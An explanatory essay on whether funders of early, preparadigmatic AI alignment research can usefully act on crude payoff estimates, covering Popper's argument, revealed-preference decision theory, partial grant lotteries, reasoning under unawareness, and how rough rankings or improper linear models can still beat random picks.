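# Acting on crude payoff estimates when research outcomes are deeply uncertain

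## What a payoff estimate is, and why skeptics reject it for early research

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including future systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of this research is at an early stage, and its funders must choose among lines of work without knowing which will produce anything useful. A payoff estimate is a judgment about how much good a line of research would do if it succeeded, how likely it is to succeed, and how soon. Critics think early research is too unpredictable for such estimates to be worth making. Scientists and funding agencies argued over this long before anyone worked on AI alignment.

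Suppose a small foundation wants to reduce the risk from advanced AI and has several research posts to fill. After some date, new results will come too late to affect the AI systems the researchers had in mind. Nobody knows when that date is, and it may be a few years or a few decades away. Three groups have applied, each with its own research agenda, meaning a line of research that applies a shared approach to a stated problem over several projects.

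- Agenda A builds monitoring tools: software that watches an AI system at work and flags behavior its operators would want to stop.
- Agenda B seeks a full explanation of how neural networks compute, detailed enough for a researcher to trace why a model does what it does.
- Agenda C seeks a mathematical theory of agents, which would state what it is for any system, artificial or biological, to have goals and act on them.

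The three are fictions, though real researchers do work of each kind.

### Four things an estimate may be about

A staff member who wonders whether agenda B will "pay off" may mean any of four things. One is whether B will succeed at all. It could fail because a large network's computation may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow.

The payoff time is the date by which an agenda's results are good enough to use. Gwern observes in *Timing Technology* that technology forecasts are often right about what will eventually happen but far less successful at predicting when. He is writing about startups, where a founder who has the right idea in the wrong year loses to someone else. The foundation faces a similar problem, since a correct theory of agents that arrives a year after the deadline comes too late to help the systems it was supposed to make safer.

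The payoff is the good an agenda does if it succeeds, which here is mainly a reduction in the risk from advanced AI. A's monitors might catch some share of dangerous behavior. A full explanation of the kind B seeks would presumably do more. C is the hardest to value because a theory's usefulness depends on what the theory turns out to be.

Last, the foundation needs to know what one more researcher would add. Agenda A could be valuable and likely to succeed but still be a poor place for the post if it already has all the engineers it can use. Good candidates may also be scarce. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a shortage of talent holds AI safety back far more than a shortage of money, and that money can't buy talent.

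A little notation shows how the four fit together. Write V for the good that success would do, P₀ for the chance that the agenda succeeds before the deadline with its present staff, and P₁ for the same chance with one more researcher. The new post is then worth

V × (P₁ − P₀).

Both probabilities depend on when success comes as well as whether it comes, since a success after the deadline counts as a failure. The formula simplifies by treating success as all-or-nothing, which fits A less well than C because A's tools can be somewhat good. For early research, people can usually offer only a crude estimate of these quantities, meaning a judgment of payoff or payoff time that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

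Evidence against estimates usually applies to only one of the four. For example, a bad record at predicting dates is not evidence that people misjudge which results would be useful.

### Preparadigmatic research and deep uncertainty

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science rests on a paradigm, a set of shared achievements from which its members learn which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Research is preparadigmatic when researchers in the field have not yet agreed on its problems, methods or standards of success. Kuhn's examples include the study of light before Newton and of electricity before Franklin, when rival schools each started over from their own foundations and disagreed about which facts mattered. Kuhn thought a paradigm wins out by doing better than its competitors on a few problems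 that practitioners regard as acute.

Putting a probability on success requires some agreement about what success would look like, which a preparadigmatic field lacks. A is the least affected of the three agendas, because its researchers can plant misbehavior in a test system and count how often the monitor catches it. B's researchers may disagree about what counts as an explanation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by its interpretability team, describes a similar problem (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks). Researchers had improved a standard error measure for one popular tool, but the team admitted that it did not know how to interpret the measure or how low the error needed to go. C is the most affected, because its researchers have no agreed definition of an agent.

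An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire doesn't know which ones will burn, but can set a premium because past records give the rate of fires. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called this risk and distinguished it from uncertainty, where no such rate is available. Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. The foundation can at least list the main ways agenda A might turn out, but it can't complete the list for agenda C because some of the possible outcomes are theories that nobody has thought of.

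"Preparadigmatic" describes the state of a field, while "deep uncertainty" describes the position of people who have to make a decision. Funders of an unsettled field tend to be in that position, but funders of a mature field can be too. Climate physics, for example, has a paradigm, but planners still can't agree on probabilities for the economy of 2100.

### The skeptic's argument

Predictive skepticism is the view that nobody can predict the payoffs and payoff times of early research well enough to guide choices. Laid out in steps, the case for it runs:

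1. Nobody can know in advance what future research will discover.
2. Breakthroughs tend to come by routes that nobody planned, so apparent progress toward a goal is a poor sign of real progress.
3. Aligning advanced AI is a one-off problem, and no set of similar past cases supplies a success rate.
4. So payoff estimates for early alignment research have no sound basis, and funders should not choose by them.

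Skeptics start from the claim that nobody can predict future knowledge, and the best-known argument for it comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues against historicism, his word for the belief that scholars can find laws of historical development and prophesy what comes next. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, quotes from his preface. Popper thought his early arguments had shown only that historicism was a poor method, and he believed he had since found a refutation that held "for strictly logical reasons". He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that no rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, so nobody can predict the future course of history. An essay in Mises Wire calls the second premise the key one, and it is the only one the skeptic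 about research needs. Popper's ground for it is that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. Anyone who could state next decade's discovery in full would already have made it.

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Stanley and Lehman argue that relentlessly pursuing an ambitious goal is a bad way to reach it, because the steps toward a distant goal rarely resemble it. They count science funding among the activities this habit has harmed. FoAM's notes on the book reproduce several of their examples. The first computers ran on vacuum tubes, whose earlier history had nothing to do with computers. Microwave technology was used for radar until 1946, when Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket. Stanley and Lehman offer the general hypothesis, which they call provocative, that inventors almost never made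 the prerequisites of a major invention with that invention in mind.

They also have experimental evidence. *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* (Hersh, 2015), a review of the book, describes an experiment in which a program had to get a robot through a simulated maze. The program repeatedly tried variations of a behavior, kept the highest-scoring ones, and varied those. One version scored behaviors by how close to the exit the robot ended up, and the other only by how much they differed from anything tried so far. The search for novelty solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the search that aimed at the exit. A robot stuck in a dead end near the exit scores well for proximity, and every move back toward the true route lowers its score. Stanley and Lehman call this deception. In a second experiment, a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk farther when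 the program rewarded new ways of moving, including new ways of falling over, than when it rewarded distance.

The maze result is good evidence that one particular estimate, distance from the exit, can be worse than useless. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can estimate anything about such a search. Novelty search got out in thirty-nine of forty runs, and anyone choosing a method for a similar maze should take that success rate into account. Nobody could have predicted its path, but its chance of getting out was quite predictable after a few runs. The maze was also small and enclosed, so a search that kept trying new places would eventually reach the exit. Research has no such boundary. Stanley and Lehman answer that the world supplies its own constraints, which is true, but those constraints don't limit how long a search will take.

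The historical examples are weak evidence for a different reason, since Stanley and Lehman picked them from among the successes. To learn whether unplanned work does better, one would also need to count the curious inquiries that led nowhere and the planned efforts that worked, and a list of famous inventions contains neither count. Some of the examples also support the argument less than they seem to. Stanley and Lehman point out that nobody invented the first engine with airplanes in mind, yet the Wright brothers needed an engine to fly. But the Wrights' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built the engine they used in 1903 specifically for that airplane. This fits the book's concession that objectives still make sense when the goal is only one stepping stone away. Agenda A may well be that close to its goal, but B and C almost certainly aren't, so the argument against objectives applies mainly to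 them.

Azoulay and Li's *Scientific Grant Funding* gives a cleaner example. The US National Science Foundation gave Ronald Rivest, a young MIT professor, a grant with the general-purpose title "concrete computational complexity". Rivest used the money to develop the RSA cryptosystem with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, which laid the foundation for secure commerce on the internet. The agency had not foreseen this, so an estimate of the grant's payoff in 1976 would have left out most of its eventual value.

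Skeptics object that AI alignment research has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their success rate is evidence about it. A publisher deciding on a first novel has thousands of such cases. Humanity has never had to align an AI system more capable than itself, so skeptics infer that there is no rate to start from. But although the problem as a whole may have no precedent, its parts have many. People have built monitoring software, and mathematicians have tried to turn vague notions into theories, sometimes with great success, as with computation and information. The difficulty is that several reference classes fit each research agenda, and they give different rates. That justifies wide error bars, but it doesn't show that past cases are no guide.

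### Newton, Darwin and the ten-year plan

Ngo made the skeptical case in a comment on the Google DeepMind post. The team had urged researchers to start from a theory of change, an account of the steps by which their work would help, and had written that it wanted its own work to pay off within about ten years. Ngo replied that such reasoning steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He wrote, in what he called a provocative version of the claim, that a theory of change is "nearly impossible" to identify in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then trying to do so before they had the theory, and finally considering only plans that they thought would work within ten years.

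The thought experiment seems right about the long-run effects of mechanics, but Newton's task in it is harder than the foundation's. He would have had to foresee the consequences of his work over three centuries and in every domain. The foundation wants to know about one consequence, a reduction in AI risk, before one (unknown) date. People at the time could make this narrower kind of judgment about Newton's work. Edmond Halley himself paid to print the *Principia* in 1687, and he didn't need to foresee satellites to see that the book was worth the money. His example applies only partly to early research, because he could already read much of the manuscript, and funders of early research have nothing comparable to read.

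Newton and Darwin are two of the most successful scientists ever, so the worry about choosing examples only from successes applies here too. Rohin Shah replied to Ngo in the same thread that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental, engineering-type work, but neither of them gave a count to support his claim.

Ngo objects to using payoff estimates as a guide. For AI safety, he writes, the concept of cost-effectiveness is "simply not very useful", and calculations that seem to favor the field mostly restate a worldview the person calculating already held. He notes that a communist could use similar reasoning to show that a proletarian revolution is cost-effective. But in his forum comments he also rejects the idea that people are clueless about the future. He argues that they can draw general lessons from experience and rely on cooperative instincts such as honesty even where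 they can't model the consequences.

### Three strengths of skepticism

People who say research is unpredictable may mean different things, and the difference matters a great deal for what a funder should do.

Skeptics may mean only that payoff estimates are noisy. Gwern's remark about timing is an example of this mild skepticism. A funder who accepts it keeps making estimates but trusts them less. Noisy estimates are still useful when the differences between agendas are large. If one agenda is a thousand times better than another, estimates that are off by a factor of ten will still rank them correctly, though they could easily misrank two agendas that differ by a factor of two.

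Or they may mean that the estimates carry no information, so that a funder who ranked agendas by estimated payoff would do no better on average than one who chose at random. Harry Kroto, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, comes close to this in his endorsement of a book on research funding by Donald Braben, where he writes that the impact of fundamental science is "impossible to assess before a fundamental advance has been made". In principle, anyone can test this claim by comparing old estimates with what happened. But Ngo thinks funders in AI safety find it hard to tell what was good research even in hindsight. If he is right, funders can't learn much from their mistakes, and skeptics will have just as much trouble proving that the estimates were useless.

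The third claim is that using estimates does harm. Kroto calls funding by expected impact dangerous for the economy, Stanley and Lehman say objectives become obstacles, and Ngo thinks theories of change drive researchers away from the best work.

The second claim is hard to reconcile with the third, though skeptics often move from one to the other as if it were a small step. If estimates carried no information, choosing by them would be like choosing by lottery, except for the wasted staff time. To produce reliably worse choices than a lottery, the estimates have to be wrong in a consistent direction, for instance by favoring work with quick and measurable results. The maze program that aimed at the exit was wrong in this way. A consistent error is itself informative, because a funder who knows that its estimates undervalue slow, hard-to-measure work can correct for that, at least roughly.

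The skeptic's position is stronger on another harm, which would occur even if the estimates were excellent. Researchers who must justify every project by its payoff may stop exploring, or promise results they don't believe in. Ngo mentions the sense of scarcity and tension that a ten-year horizon would have produced in Newton and Darwin. But this harm comes from making researchers plan around estimates, and a funder can form its own view of agenda C without asking C's mathematicians to defend a date. Relying on curiosity instead isn't safe either, since curiosity also drove much of the research that produced advanced AI.

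### What Popper's argument leaves open

Popper's argument is the only one of these presented as a logical proof. Suppose somebody predicts, in full, a theory that scientists will discover in ten years. That person then already has the theory, so scientists will not discover it in ten years, which contradicts the prediction. The contradiction arises only because the prediction includes the content of the discovery. A person can predict that someone will probably prove a conjecture within ten years, and be right, without having a proof.

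Popper limits his conclusion in the preface. He allows that economists and others can still predict what will happen under given conditions, and says he has refuted prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events. This limit doesn't help research funders much, because they are paying for the growth of knowledge. The reply to Popper therefore has to rely on the difference between predicting what a discovery will be and estimating the chance of making it.

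*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply to the DeepMind post, uses Galileo's telescope as an example. Galileo showed the Venetian Senate how his instrument could pick out distant ships, then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. Bau says he could never have guessed that he would see the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been wrestling with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope might help. Bau agreed, and added that Copernicus had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth orbits the Sun. No one in 1609 could have foreseen the moons, but an astronomer who knew of the dispute over Copernicus's proposal, and heard that someone could now magnify the sky twenty-fold, had some reason to expect a result that bore on it.

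The distinction is less useful for estimating the size of a payoff than for estimating the chance of success. A discovery's value often depends on its content, so not knowing the content makes the value hard to estimate too. This is a very small problem for agenda A, because its researchers can describe the tool they mean to build. It is a large problem for agenda C, because the foundation might form a view on whether mathematicians will produce some respectable theory of agents and still have little idea whether that theory would make any AI system safer.

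The logical point also doesn't show that people judge such chances well. In 1986 the mathematician Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's last theorem, then more than three centuries old, would follow from a certain conjecture about elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles took this as a reason to start work on the conjecture, and within a decade he had a proof. His former supervisor, John Coates, had not expected to see one in his lifetime. Both men were experts in the same field with much the same evidence, and neither knew in 1986 what the proof would contain, yet they judged its chances very differently.

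## Whether every funding choice already contains an estimate

Andrew Wiles had no need to write down his odds before he started on Fermat's last theorem. But he gave the problem most of the next seven years, which would be hard to understand if he had put his chance at one in a million. Many defenders of payoff estimates think every choice of research is like this. Whoever makes the choice is already relying on an estimate, and can only decide whether to write it down. Applied to the foundation and its applicants, the argument runs:

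1. The foundation has to do something with its research post, and leaving it empty is one of the options.
2. If it funds one agenda over another, it treats that agenda as the better bet, which means relying on an estimate of its payoff and its chance of success.
3. Colleagues can check an estimate that the foundation states, and they can't check one that it leaves unstated.
4. So the foundation should state its estimate.

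In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt observes that people don't know, even to within a factor of ten, how hard it would be to build an economical fusion reactor or settle the Goldbach conjecture. They decide what to work on anyway, so they are "implicitly making some judgements" about when the work is worthwhile, and those judgments may be wrong. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, acted on the same idea in early 2016, when its staff began attaching numerical probabilities to events that bore on their grants. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* explains that the aim was to "pull out the implicit predictions" behind its decisions and see later how accurate they had been.

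But a judgment that some work is worthwhile is vaguer than a probability. The best-known attempt to derive probabilities from such judgments comes from decision theory.

### What Ramsey and Savage proved

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to read a person's degrees of belief off the bets she would accept. Suppose a program officer at the foundation would be equally happy with one unit of good for certain, or with ten units if agenda C succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ramsey would say that she believes in C's success to degree 1/10. In general, if she is indifferent between a sure outcome worth s and a gamble worth w if she wins and l if she loses, her degree of belief in winning is

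(s − l) / (w − l).

The formula needs a scale of worth. To get one, Ramsey looked for an event that the person choosing doesn't care about in itself and thinks is as likely to happen as not. She shows that she thinks this by not minding which side of a bet on the event she takes.

Leonard Savage proved a more general result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He set out conditions on a person's preferences among actions. One of them, completeness, requires that for any two actions she either prefers one or is indifferent. Another requires that if two actions have the same result in some circumstances, her preference between them doesn't depend on what that shared result is. Anyone who meets all of Savage's conditions chooses as if she had assigned a probability to every event and a value to every outcome, then taken the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value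 is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The proof shows only that people who meet Savage's conditions choose as if they held probabilities. A cyclist who stays upright behaves as if she were solving equations of motion, though most cyclists couldn't write one down. Similarly, a theorist may be able to describe a foundation's grants with a set of probabilities that nobody there has ever had in mind. The probabilities also needn't reflect anything about the world. An officer who gives C a 90% chance because of a dream can satisfy every one of Savage's conditions. Some other derivations of expected-value maximization don't help here because they assume the probabilities from the start, as the forum essay *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* observes.

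Different estimates can also explain the same choices. An officer who funds C may think it has a 10% chance of doing ten units of good, or a 1% chance of doing a hundred. The expected value is one unit in both cases, so she would make the same choices between C and other grants. Savage derives a unique set of probabilities only by assuming that she has preferences over every conceivable action, including many strange bets, and that a given prize is worth the same to her whatever else happens. A few dozen grants can't reveal all of those preferences.

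### The break-even method

It is much easier to work out what the foundation would have to believe for its choice to make sense. Suppose that C's success would be worth ten times A's, that the two cost the same, and that neither will go ahead without the new post. Suppose also that A has a 50% chance of succeeding before the deadline. Count A's success as one unit of good. Funding A is then worth 0.5 units and funding C is worth 10 × P, where P is C's chance of success. Preferring C for its payoff requires P to be at least 5%. With V for the value of success, the rule is

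P(C) ≥ P(A) × V(A) / V(C).

If C cost twice as much as A, it would need 10%.

When an agenda already has staff, a new post is worth only what it adds. Suppose C's mathematicians have an 8% chance without the new researcher and a 10% chance with her. The post raises C's chance by two percentage points, which is worth 0.2 units, while the same post would add 0.5 units at A. C would need a rise of five points to match A, so someone who compared its total chance of 10% with the 5% threshold would fund C by mistake.

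The threshold also depends on two numbers that the foundation may not know well:

| Value of C's success | If A's chance is 20% | If A's chance is 50% | If A's chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times A's | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 10 times A's | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 100 times A's | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A's chance of success matters much less here than the value of a theory of agents. If the tenfold ratio is off by a factor of ten in either direction, C's threshold could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. The staff should probably spend their meeting discussing what a theory would be good for rather than the odds on the monitoring tools.

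The method helps most because it is often easier to judge whether C's chance is above 5% than to estimate the chance itself. Two officers who put it at 15% and 40% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates favor funding C. The method can also expose unclear reasoning that colleagues would want explained. If an officer wants to fund C but puts its chance at about 1%, either she values the theory at more than ten times A's tools or she has a reason other than payoff.

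This kind of checking doesn't require waiting for results, which matters because the usual check, comparing forecasts with what happened, is slow in alignment research. Open Philanthropy can score a prediction about what a grantee will do next year, but nobody can score an 8% chance that C succeeds before the deadline until the deadline has passed. Even then, C's failure would be only weak evidence against the estimate, because an 8% chance usually ends in failure. Before the deadline, colleagues can at least ask whether the 8% fits with the officer's other estimates and whether people who know the field find it absurd.

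The contrast between stated and unstated estimates is a bit too sharp, though. An auditor could learn something about the foundation's unstated estimates by reviewing its grants and finding that no slow project had ever won funding, but it would take ten years of grants to show this.

### Picking, and preferences with gaps

The weakest step in the argument is from choosing an agenda to treating it as the better bet. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes choosing, which people do for reasons, from picking, which they do between options they are indifferent about. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a guest who is offered a bowl of candies that all look identical to her. She may take only one and would rather have one than none, so she has a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one. The foundation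 could similarly be sure that it should fill the post but have no reason to prefer A to B.

Picking is an exception, but a narrower one than it looks. A funder who is strictly indifferent between two agendas has in effect judged their payoffs to be equal, which is a demanding estimate. A small improvement to one option can test for indifference. If two cans of soup are alike, a five-cent coupon on one is enough to decide between them. But if A's team offered to do its work for 1% less, an officer who couldn't decide between A and C yesterday almost certainly still couldn't, so she wasn't indifferent. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this resistance to small improvements as the mark of options that can't be compared.

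A person in that state has incomplete preferences, meaning that she prefers neither A nor C but doesn't consider them equal. Savage's theorem doesn't apply to her because it assumes completeness. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. In 1986 Truman Bewley used Knight's idea of uncertainty to model such people with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In his model, a person prefers one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. If the officer can say only that C's chance lies between 1% and 20%, then C is worth between 0.1 and 2 units and A is worth 0.5, so she prefers neither. If her range were 6% to 20%, she would prefer C.

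Defenders of completeness reply that people with gaps in their preferences can lose money by following them. Suppose the foundation has a contract with A at a discount. It swaps this for a contract with C, which it doesn't consider worse. Then it swaps C for A at full price, which it doesn't consider worse than C either. It now has the same agenda at a higher price. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, answers that this argument depends on a questionable principle called decision-tree separability. Roughly, the principle is that people should ignore how they arrived at a decision when they make it. A foundation that takes the earlier discount into account can refuse the last swap.

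If the foundation's preferences are incomplete, funding C shows at most that it hasn't judged C to be worse, not that it considers C the better bet. Even this depends on an estimate, since a range from 1% to 20% excludes many probabilities.

People may also call a choice picking when it isn't. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch. An officer who feels that agenda C is better but can't say why is acting on a hunch, and that hunch may well contain an estimate. It probably does if her supposed picks keep going to mathematicians.

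### Choosing for other reasons, or by lot

Wiles had wanted to prove Fermat's last theorem since he was ten, so his seven years of work may be better evidence of how much he loved the problem than of the odds he gave himself. Similarly, a researcher may work on agenda C out of curiosity, and a donor may fund it because the mathematics is beautiful, without either of them comparing its payoff with A's.

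Personal fit is a mixed case. If a mathematician joins C because she would be miserable writing monitoring software, her reason is about her own life. But she would also be bad at writing it, so her fit affects how much she would add to either agenda. A foundation that hires for fit to get better results is still estimating P₁ − P₀, the difference she would make to the chance of success. Likewise, a funder who backs curious people because curiosity leads to discoveries has made a payoff estimate, though for a policy rather than for agenda C in particular.

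Many science funders now use partial lotteries for some of their decisions. Reviewers evaluate the applications, and a random draw, with odds that depend on the evaluations, selects the winners. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) lists the Swiss National Science Foundation and the European Research Council among the funders that have adopted them, and says one practical motive is to reduce the time reviewers spend deliberating over small differences in quality. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2022) designed a three-year trial in which reviewers sorted applications into fundable, not fundable and a grey zone, and only those in the grey zone went to a draw.

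In 2022 the British Academy began its own trial of a partial lottery, for grants of up to £10,000 for research in the humanities and social sciences. The Academy says its Fellows first check each application against a quality threshold, and a lottery then selects from those that pass. In one 2025–26 round it made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications.

The lottery seems to have changed who applies. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond) found a significant rise in applications overall, and a disproportionately large one among Asian and British Asian researchers. *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported that after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were also winning grants.

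It is harder to say whether the lottery has changed the research. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026) reports an average of 2.5 publications and six dissemination activities per award, with over £17 of further funding for every £1 invested. These averages can't show whether a panel would have chosen better without the same figures for panel-selected grants to compare them with. The Academy has extended the trial by three years to analyze changes in research outcomes.

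New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among short-listed applicants since 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used this as a randomized trial to compare winners with losers, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. This kind of comparison measures how funding affects the people who receive it, but not whether reviewers could have ranked the short list usefully.

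A draw involves no estimate of which application in the pool is better, so it is a counterexample to the claim that every choice treats the winner as the better bet. But someone still has to decide who goes into the pool and that further ranking isn't worth the trouble. That second decision seems sensible with over a thousand applications for small grants, but the foundation would have much more at stake. If C is really worth 2 units and A 0.5, tossing a coin between them yields 1.25 on average, which is 0.75 less than funding C. If the staff have no idea which agenda is better, they lose nothing by tossing the coin. The appeal of a lottery therefore depends on how good the staff's estimates are. *Funding Research Randomly* (2026), which compares peer review with pure and partial lotteries, likewise finds trade-offs among selecting the best applications, keeping costs down, and being impartial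 and fair.

### Unawareness, and having no best guess

Anthony DiGiovanni has a deeper objection, which concerns people who want to do the most good they can, counting every consequence for everyone, however distant. He argues that nobody has thought of many of the possible consequences of their actions, except perhaps in the vaguest outline. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, they need some reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding is too coarse to provide such a reason for any pair of actions.

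Agenda C shows how this could happen. A theory of agents might help developers build AI systems that do what people intend. It might also help them build more capable systems sooner, which would bring the deadline closer, and it might have effects that nobody has imagined. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, therefore replaces the single expected value with an interval. He considers any one number arbitrary and doesn't think more thought would reveal a true one. If the value of C's success ran from −5 to +10, the break-even method would give no threshold, because raising the chance of success might only raise the chance of harm.

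He also replies to people who point out that the foundation must choose something. He writes that being forced to choose doesn't settle whether anyone has an impartial reason to choose A or C. He is right, so having to choose can't by itself give the foundation a best guess it didn't already have.

The foundation could answer that its question is far narrower than DiGiovanni's, because it concerns only AI risk before a deadline and not the rest of the cosmos. This answer helps with agenda A. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their comparisons where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases, and builders of monitoring software have some of both. Agenda C's mathematicians have very little of either, so the objection still has force for them even on the narrow question.

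Richard Ngo replies that people lack precise models in ordinary decisions too, and presumably aren't clueless there. DiGiovanni answers that cluelessness starts when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, complains that it is unclear where this line falls. He is right, but we can't infer from that which side of the line C is on.

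The best reply is Elliott Thornley's essay, which won first prize among 76 entries in a competition for critiques that the Effective Altruism Forum held in August 2026 (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Thornley accepts that a person may have a range of probabilities and no best guess, and shows that some choices are still mistakes. The judges, including DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds.

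Here is a version for the foundation. Its staff can't exclude any probability between 1% and 99% that advanced AI will resemble today's neural networks. An interpretability grant would do 100 units of good if it does and nothing otherwise. A theory grant would do 100 units if it doesn't and nothing otherwise. A cautious grant would do 20 units either way. Compared one at a time, neither of the ambitious grants is clearly better than the cautious one, because each might be worth as little as 1 unit. But suppose the foundation tosses a fair coin between the two ambitious grants. If p is the probability of resemblance, the toss is worth

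½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50

units, whatever p is. The cautious grant is therefore a mistake on every probability the staff consider possible.

In general, under standard assumptions, if an option isn't the best on any probability in the range, some random mixture of the other options beats it on all of them. Thornley concludes that a person without a best guess should choose an option that is best on at least one probability in the range, such as the one she would give if forced to name a number.

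Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, considers this very thin support, since an option that is best under one probability may look terrible under another. He is right that it often won't decide between agendas. In the example, it rules out the cautious grant but doesn't settle which ambitious grant to make. Even so, it requires a funder who has no best guess, and who cares about payoffs, to ask whether any defensible estimate would support the grant, which is hard to do without making some estimates.

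Suppose the foundation funds C and tells its donors that it doesn't make payoff estimates, because nobody can predict where a theory will lead. That may be true if it drew C's name from a hat or simply liked the mathematics. But if it passed over A because a theory of agents would do ten times as much good as better monitoring tools, its reasoning depends on an unstated estimate, since the grant makes sense only if C's chance of success could reasonably be 5% or more.

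## Rough rankings, and why the top-ranked agenda tends to disappoint

With one post to fill, the foundation only has to know which agenda would do the most good. That often takes much less knowledge than estimating how much good each would do, because an error that multiplies every payoff by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the staff put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% when it is really 50%. If each agenda would remove some fixed share of the risk, their estimates for A, B and C are all too low by the same factor of fifty.

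Other errors still affect the ranking. If the deadline is further away than the staff think, C gains far more than A, because A's tools would have been ready in time anyway. A ranking is also not enough for some decisions, because the staff can't tell from it whether the best agenda is worth its cost, or whether C would still beat A at twice the price.

Defenders of crude estimates therefore claim only that a rough ranking is often enough to choose by, even when the numbers behind it are badly wrong.

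### When a ranking beats a random pick

Suppose ten agendas apply, and their true values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The correlation r between the staff's estimates and the true values measures how good the estimates are. At r = 1 the ranking is perfect, at r = 0 the estimates have nothing to do with the truth, and below zero the agendas that look better tend to be worse. If the errors also follow a bell curve, an agenda whose estimate lies z standard deviations above the average estimate has an expected true value r × z standard deviations above the average agenda. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best-looking agenda beats a random pick by

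1.54 × r

standard deviations. With r = 0.3 the gain is 0.46. With three applicants instead of ten, 1.54 becomes 0.85 and the gain falls to 0.25.

A correlation of 0.3 between estimates and true values is weak. It puts two agendas in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But even weak estimates are useful when payoffs differ enormously. If values follow a lognormal distribution, their natural logarithms follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 2 on that logarithmic scale, an agenda one standard deviation above the median is about seven times as valuable as the median, and one two standard deviations above is about 55 times as valuable. If the 0.3 correlation also holds on the logarithmic scale, the agenda with the highest estimate out of ten has an expected value about 2.2 times the average.

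| Correlation r | Bell-curve values: gain over a random pick, in standard deviations | Lognormal values: worth of the top pick, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 3.4 |

The multiples in the last column are averages, and most of their size comes from a few huge successes. At r = 0.3, the typical top pick is worth only about a third as much as the average agenda. A funder who ranks this way does better over many grants, even though most of the grants will disappoint.

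All of this depends on r being positive. At zero the ranking gains nothing, and below zero it does worse than a random pick.

### Adding up crude scores

Psychologists have long studied how much skill people need to rank well, and the answer is surprisingly little if they go about it in the right way. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described a test with graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated only 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. Dawes then took each applicant's test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college, put the three on a common scale, and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated 0.48 with the later ratings. For someone picking the best of ten applicants, that would raise the gain from 0.29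 to 0.74 standard deviations. (The committee's figure is shaky, since it covers only 23 of the 111 students.)

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, generated ten thousand scoring rules with random weights for each of five data sets. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favor. On average, these rules matched or beat the human judges in all five data sets, and equal weights did even better.

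Dawes thought this happens because people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated each case's overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the coded features did.

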